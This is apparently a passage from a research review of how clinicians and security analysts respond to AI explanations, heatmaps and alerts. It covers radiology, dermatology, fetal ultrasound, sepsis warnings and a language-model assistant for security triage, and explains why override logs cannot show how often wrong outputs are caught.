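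To remove such differences, the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Among these patients, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But it still did better than the short answer in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right (p = 0.016), so it may have made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept right diagnoses.

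The radiologists followed the model's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes and 90.8% of the time when it didn't. If they had judged the model by its reasoning, the mistakes should have made them less likely to accept the diagnoses. They may have recognised these diagnoses themselves and paid little attention to the steps.

The results for the list are more worrying, since listing alternatives is normal medical practice and should encourage doctors to consider them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. The comparison has a weakness, because the model's first choice was wrong for seven patients in the list format and only four or five in the others. Some of the extra mistakes may have been hard to spot.

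### Whether expertise explains the difference

A small benefit in both groups would fit both the skin and radiology results, so they conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the physicians includes a benefit of up to 4.4 points from text, and the interval for the radiologists starts at a benefit of 0.3. Neither study showed that a longer explanation helped experts reject more wrong advice than an answer alone or a short answer did.

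Expertise is one possible cause of the difference, if it is real. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people treat the explanation as evidence. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, while the primary care physicians were working on difficult skin conditions outside their specialty and averaged six years in practice. But Chanda and colleagues found no correlation between experience and improvement among dermatologists who saw named features and markings.

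The explanations were also produced differently. In the skin study, a separate model made the diagnosis, and the language model then had to justify it. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The comparison groups also differed, since the radiologists' "short answer" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a reason.

Differences in the task may matter even more. A radiologist could compare a step such as "numerous masses in the liver" with the patient's description, which already listed the main findings. The physicians had only a photo, and the explanations they were given often cited features that were hard to make out. This would explain why longer reasoning was more useful in radiology, but the studies differ in too many ways to test that explanation. Researchers would need to give the same cases and explanations to specialists, general physicians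 and students, and count how often each group adopts a wrong suggestion.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in the skin study gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered each photo with that answer hidden. More people deferred to the AI when its answer came first. The average increase was 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences, and 19 points among physicians with written text.

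This is weaker evidence for asking clinicians to decide first than Xu and colleagues claim. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, the 19-point difference amounts to three or four people, and the measure of deference has the problems described above. Deciding first also made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis more when doctors saw them before forming a view. Both effects could be real, because early advice may make people agree more often with an AI that is usually right. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better by copying it every time.

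A person who checks alerts can't judge a case before seeing any of the model's output, because the alert is part of that output. Fraud-detection software, for example, could still hide the score and the reasons until the analyst has looked at the order and recorded an opinion. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

### Example images and fetal age

The study in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* shows how much an average can hide. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor had to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from an ultrasound image of its head. Normally they would measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart.

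Participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of a known age. The estimates cut the average error by about eight days, to 15.7 days. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant (p = 0.6). Everyone did the stages in the same order, so practice may also have helped. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

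With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of the images to 98%. Another went from 97% to 69% and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days, because the model's estimates were usually more accurate than the clinician's.

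Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The people who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to be those who had improved, but with ten people this correlation is suggestive at best. In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, by contrast, doctors' ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the AI.

The researchers also measured overreliance, which is harder to define when an estimate can be slightly wrong. They counted a clinician as overrelying if she moved towards the model's estimate when it was further from the truth than her first estimate. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician says 28 and the model says 33. If she changes her answer to 30, this counts as overreliance even though her new answer is exactly right, because the model's estimate was worse than her first one. Explanations did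 not significantly change how often clinicians relied on the model appropriately, but they slightly increased clinicians' confidence.

Several clinicians found the example images confusing. They were used to measurements and anatomical landmarks, but the explanations relied on a general likeness. Named concepts might fit their way of working better, but the researchers chose a method without them to avoid labeling concepts by hand.

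Heatmaps gave a similarly small benefit in a study of 35 neurosurgeons that Ud Din and colleagues include in their review. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not significant.

### Named findings and wrong diagnoses

A concept label could give clinicians the information that the heatmap of the biased pneumonia model left out. If the screen had listed "low bone density" as the main reason for predicting pneumonia, a clinician would only have had to judge whether bone density is relevant to a lung infection. No experiment has compared a label like this with a heatmap.

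The label could appear only if the model had a concept for bone density. A concept bottleneck model for pneumonia would probably have a list of lung findings, and the patient's age could leak into the score for one of them. The clinician would then see "cloudy area in the lung: 0.8", which looks like a good reason. She might catch the error by checking the X-ray, but the explanation wouldn't show her that the model was biased.

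Concepts may be most misleading when they are correct but the diagnosis is wrong. The mole, for example, really was asymmetrical. In the X-ray experiment, the text that radiologists had rated as more correct misled people most. A delivery address that really is new could mislead a fraud analyst in the same way.

The bird experiment by Bogani and colleagues could not test this, because all of the model's mistakes came from misread concepts. To test it, researchers would have to combine right and wrong answers with right and wrong concepts, as Kayser and colleagues did with text and heatmaps.

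The X-ray results also suggest showing where a concept appears as well as naming it. When the AI was wrong, people did better with text and a heatmap than with text alone, perhaps because the heatmap gave them a specific place to look. The system that Chanda and colleagues tested both names concepts and marks where they appear. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study by the same group, found that text- and region-based explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. That could make them less likely to question a wrong diagnosis that comes with familiar terms and neat markings.

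## What has been observed in working systems

Researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice in an experiment because they planted it themselves. In a hospital or a security centre, nobody has a list of the wrong alerts, but researchers can still record whether people use a system, how long they take and how often they override it. They have recorded some of these measures for a pneumonia detector, a sepsis alarm and an assistant for security analysts, none of which used concept explanations.

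### Pneumonia heatmaps in two emergency departments

In March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, two emergency departments in southern California started using a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Physicians saw a coloured copy of each X-ray beside the ordinary one, as Carlile, Hurt and colleagues describe in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*. The colours showed the predicted probability of pneumonia at each point, so the heatmap displayed the network's prediction rather than an explanation of it.

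Over one month, the researchers surveyed 45 physicians about 202 X-rays while they were treating the patients. In 41 cases (20%), the physician said that the map had contributed to a decision. Physicians could choose more than one kind of decision:

| Decision the map contributed to | Cases |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Which tests to order | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
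| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The original study never compared diagnoses with and without the map, so it doesn't support the description in Ud Din and colleagues' review of a deployment in which physicians did not change their diagnoses. It also doesn't show that six diagnoses changed, since the map could have "contributed" by confirming what a physician already thought.

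Some physicians said the map had revealed faint signs of disease they had missed. Several ordered COVID-19 tests because of the map, and some of those tests were positive. But the paper doesn't report how often the map led to an unnecessary test or falsely reassured someone.

### What an unchanged decision can mean

In the other 161 cases, the physicians said the map had not contributed. Ignoring it could often have been right. In earlier tests, the network detected 82.8% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 27.4% of X-rays without pneumonia. If 30 of every 100 patients had pneumonia, it would flag about 44 X-rays and be wrong about 19 of them.

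A physician who sticks to her first diagnosis could be in any of four situations:

| | Map is right | Map is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She already agreed with it | Nothing needed to change | Both made the same mistake |
| She disagreed with it | She missed a chance to correct herself | She rejected a wrong output |

She might also not have looked at the map. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need her diagnosis before and after she saw the map, and a reliable answer, such as a later CT scan result. The survey collected none of these. Physicians could also decline to take part, and the survey had no comparison group working without the map.

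### Sepsis alerts without reasons

A hospital system in Philadelphia used a model called Early Warning System 2.0 to predict severe sepsis in patients outside intensive care. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) report that when the system flagged a patient, staff received an alert with recent laboratory results, 48 hours of vital signs and a request to examine the patient. Their description includes no reasons for the model's prediction, so the alert does not seem to have explained it.

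In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff about 362 of these alerts. They received first responses from 180 nurses and 107 "providers" (physicians and other clinicians who direct treatment).

| Response | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| The alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| They found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
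| Their view of the patient's risk did not change | 55% | 62% |
| The alert was helpful (asked within six hours) | 42% | 16% |

The response rates were only 50% for nurses and 30% for providers, so the people who answered may not be typical.

*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the same survey, covers 247 of the alerts. People who found the alert unhelpful complained that it responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities they already knew about. They wanted more relevant alerts and new information. A list of the measurements that raised the score might have repeated what they already knew, although it could also have helped them dismiss an irrelevant alert faster.

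*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, found that some distrusted electronic sepsis warnings. Their reasons included a lack of transparency, frequent false alarms and the fatigue those alarms caused.

The low rate of changed care doesn't show that staff were ignoring good alerts, because an alert that is false, or that arrives after treatment has begun, often shouldn't change care. When Giannini and colleagues tested the model on past patients, only 29% of those it flagged developed severe sepsis or septic shock. Once the alerts were live, 27% of flagged patients already had orders for tests or antibiotics that suggested staff suspected sepsis.

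### Comparing care with and without the alert

Giannini and colleagues also had a comparison group, which the survey lacked. For almost six months, the model ran silently and recorded which patients it would have flagged. The hospitals then turned the alerts on for about eight months. The researchers could then compare 1,540 patients flagged during the silent period with 2,137 flagged when staff received the alerts.

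With alerts, staff ordered slightly more tests for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, and gave more intravenous fluids. They did not start antibiotics significantly sooner, and deaths did not differ significantly. Flagged patients who needed intensive care got there sooner. Among those whom staff had not already suspected of having sepsis, the median time to transfer fell from 24 hours to 8.

This comparison can detect effects that clinicians don't notice or remember, but it is weaker than a randomised trial because other things may have changed between the two periods. It also measures only the effect of the alert as a whole. To measure what an explanation adds, a hospital would have to send the same alerts with and without one.

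Comparing quick and slow responses to alerts gives less reliable evidence. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients' risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. But nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, so they may have responded fastest to patients with typical symptoms, who might also have been easier to treat.

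### A tool that gathers evidence for security analysts

Two researchers spent 14 months working as analysts in a university's security centre and built an assistant based on what they learned. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, call it the Companion. It uses a language model to investigate alerts from the centre's detection systems, most of which turn out to be harmless:

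1. It looks up the outside internet address in databases of known threats.
2. It searches the university's logs for the computer that contacted the address.
3. It identifies the computer and its owner.
4. It drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommendation.

The Companion can read records but can't change anything on the network. An analyst reviews the draft and decides how to close the case.

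Unlike an explanation of a model's score, the Companion's output adds facts that the analyst would otherwise have to look up. Faithfulness matters less for such facts. A log entry that links an address to a student's laptop is useful whatever led the software to retrieve it, as long as the entry is genuine and relevant. But the Companion selects which information to retrieve, so it can leave out something important. Its verdict is also a model output that the analyst has to check.

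At first, the drafts described the results of each search in words. Analysts were reluctant to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have generated because it handled only text.

Analysts used the Companion on three cases in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later cases. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. However, the researchers made other changes during this period, and keeping a screenshot doesn't prove that an analyst examined it.

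### What analysts kept and what they changed

Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 cases, and three of them handled 100 of these. The analysts reused some or all of the draft text in 91% of cases, agreed with the verdict in 67% and kept the recommendation in 69%. Text reuse alone would therefore overstate how often they accepted the Companion's judgement.

The 69% is also inflated, because drafts with a "benign" verdict recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to reject. Among the other 70 drafts, analysts removed the recommended action from 34, or almost half. In two of those 34, someone had already taken the action.

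The paper's counts imply the following final verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts often downgraded verdicts to less serious ones, but they never overturned any of the 38 "benign" verdicts. Those may all have been correct, but if one was wrong, the analyst closed a real attack as harmless. The analysts' agreement doesn't rule this out, because analysts in Bono's phishing experiment often accepted wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

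Local knowledge explains some of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of internet tunnel, which students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool to find this out, so an explanation of its reasoning could not have supplied that fact.

### Errors in the security study

Banstola and colleagues examined the seven cases in which the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". They considered only one a clear error by the Companion. In that case, the alert included a link to known malware as background information, and the draft described the malware as if it were on the university's computer. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the question was how seriously to take the attempt.

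They also found other problems in the records:

- In 12 cases, searches came back empty and the analyst had to fill in missing evidence by hand.
- In five, text from the Companion's own instructions appeared in the draft.
- In two, the Companion called one of its tools incorrectly, which produced a visible error.
- In one, it invented a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result.

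The analyst discovered the invented address by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but one case doesn't show how often analysts catch errors. The researchers compared drafts with the underlying records, so they might have noticed other invented details. They did not have anyone independently reinvestigate the alerts, so they could have missed a wrong verdict based on genuine evidence if the analyst agreed with it.

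In 26 cases, analysts removed the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have resolved the doubt using what they knew about the network, or just preferred a cleaner report. In the second case, the next reader would lose a useful warning.

With the Companion, two of the three main analysts closed alerts in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They estimated that they took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, without it. The third analyst's median was 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for a routine case and 20 to 30 for a complex one. All three said the Companion saved time. The comparison is rough because nobody timed them working without it, and analysts chose which alerts to give it. Shorter times could also mean that analysts searched less, checked less or both.

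### Why override counts can't measure error catching

An override log records when someone rejects or changes a model's output. The number of overrides combines two very different things:

overrides = wrong outputs rejected + right outputs rejected

Suppose an organisation adds explanations to its alerts and the number of overrides falls from 300 to 200 per thousand. If 300 of every thousand alerts are wrong, either of these changes could have happened:

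| | Before | After, if explanations help | After, if they only persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts rejected (of 300) | 150 | 150 | 110 |
| Right alerts rejected (of 700) | 150 | 50 | 90 |
| Total overrides | 300 | 200 | 200 |

The log shows 200 overrides in both the second and third columns. In the second, reviewers catch as many errors as before and reject fewer correct alerts. In the third, they miss 40 more errors, and their ability to tell correct alerts from wrong ones stays the same (d′ of about 0.8).

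Organisations often learn the truth about only some of their alerts. A cardholder may report a fraudulent payment weeks after an analyst approved it, but a customer whose honest payment was rejected may shop elsewhere without complaining. In a hospital, a correct sepsis alert can look false because early treatment kept the patient from developing severe sepsis. A security team may never discover an attack that an analyst dismissed.

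Even if an organisation knew whether every alert was correct, it would need a comparison group to tell whether the explanations had any effect. Reviewers might catch more errors after an update because they have more practice, or because the new errors are easier to spot.

Logs are better suited to showing what analysts do over time, such as whether they stop opening explanations after a few months, spend less time on each alert or override alerts less often. None of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model, grew tired of its explanations or lost skills.

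No published study appears to have logged overrides in a working alert system with concept explanations. The closest are the ultrasound study by Bashir and colleagues and the study of "red flags" at the bank OCBC, but neither reports how often people rejected wrong outputs. A log of concept corrections could be more informative than an ordinary override log. For example, a colleague could check a correction to "suspicious delivery" without waiting to learn whether the payment was fraudulent.
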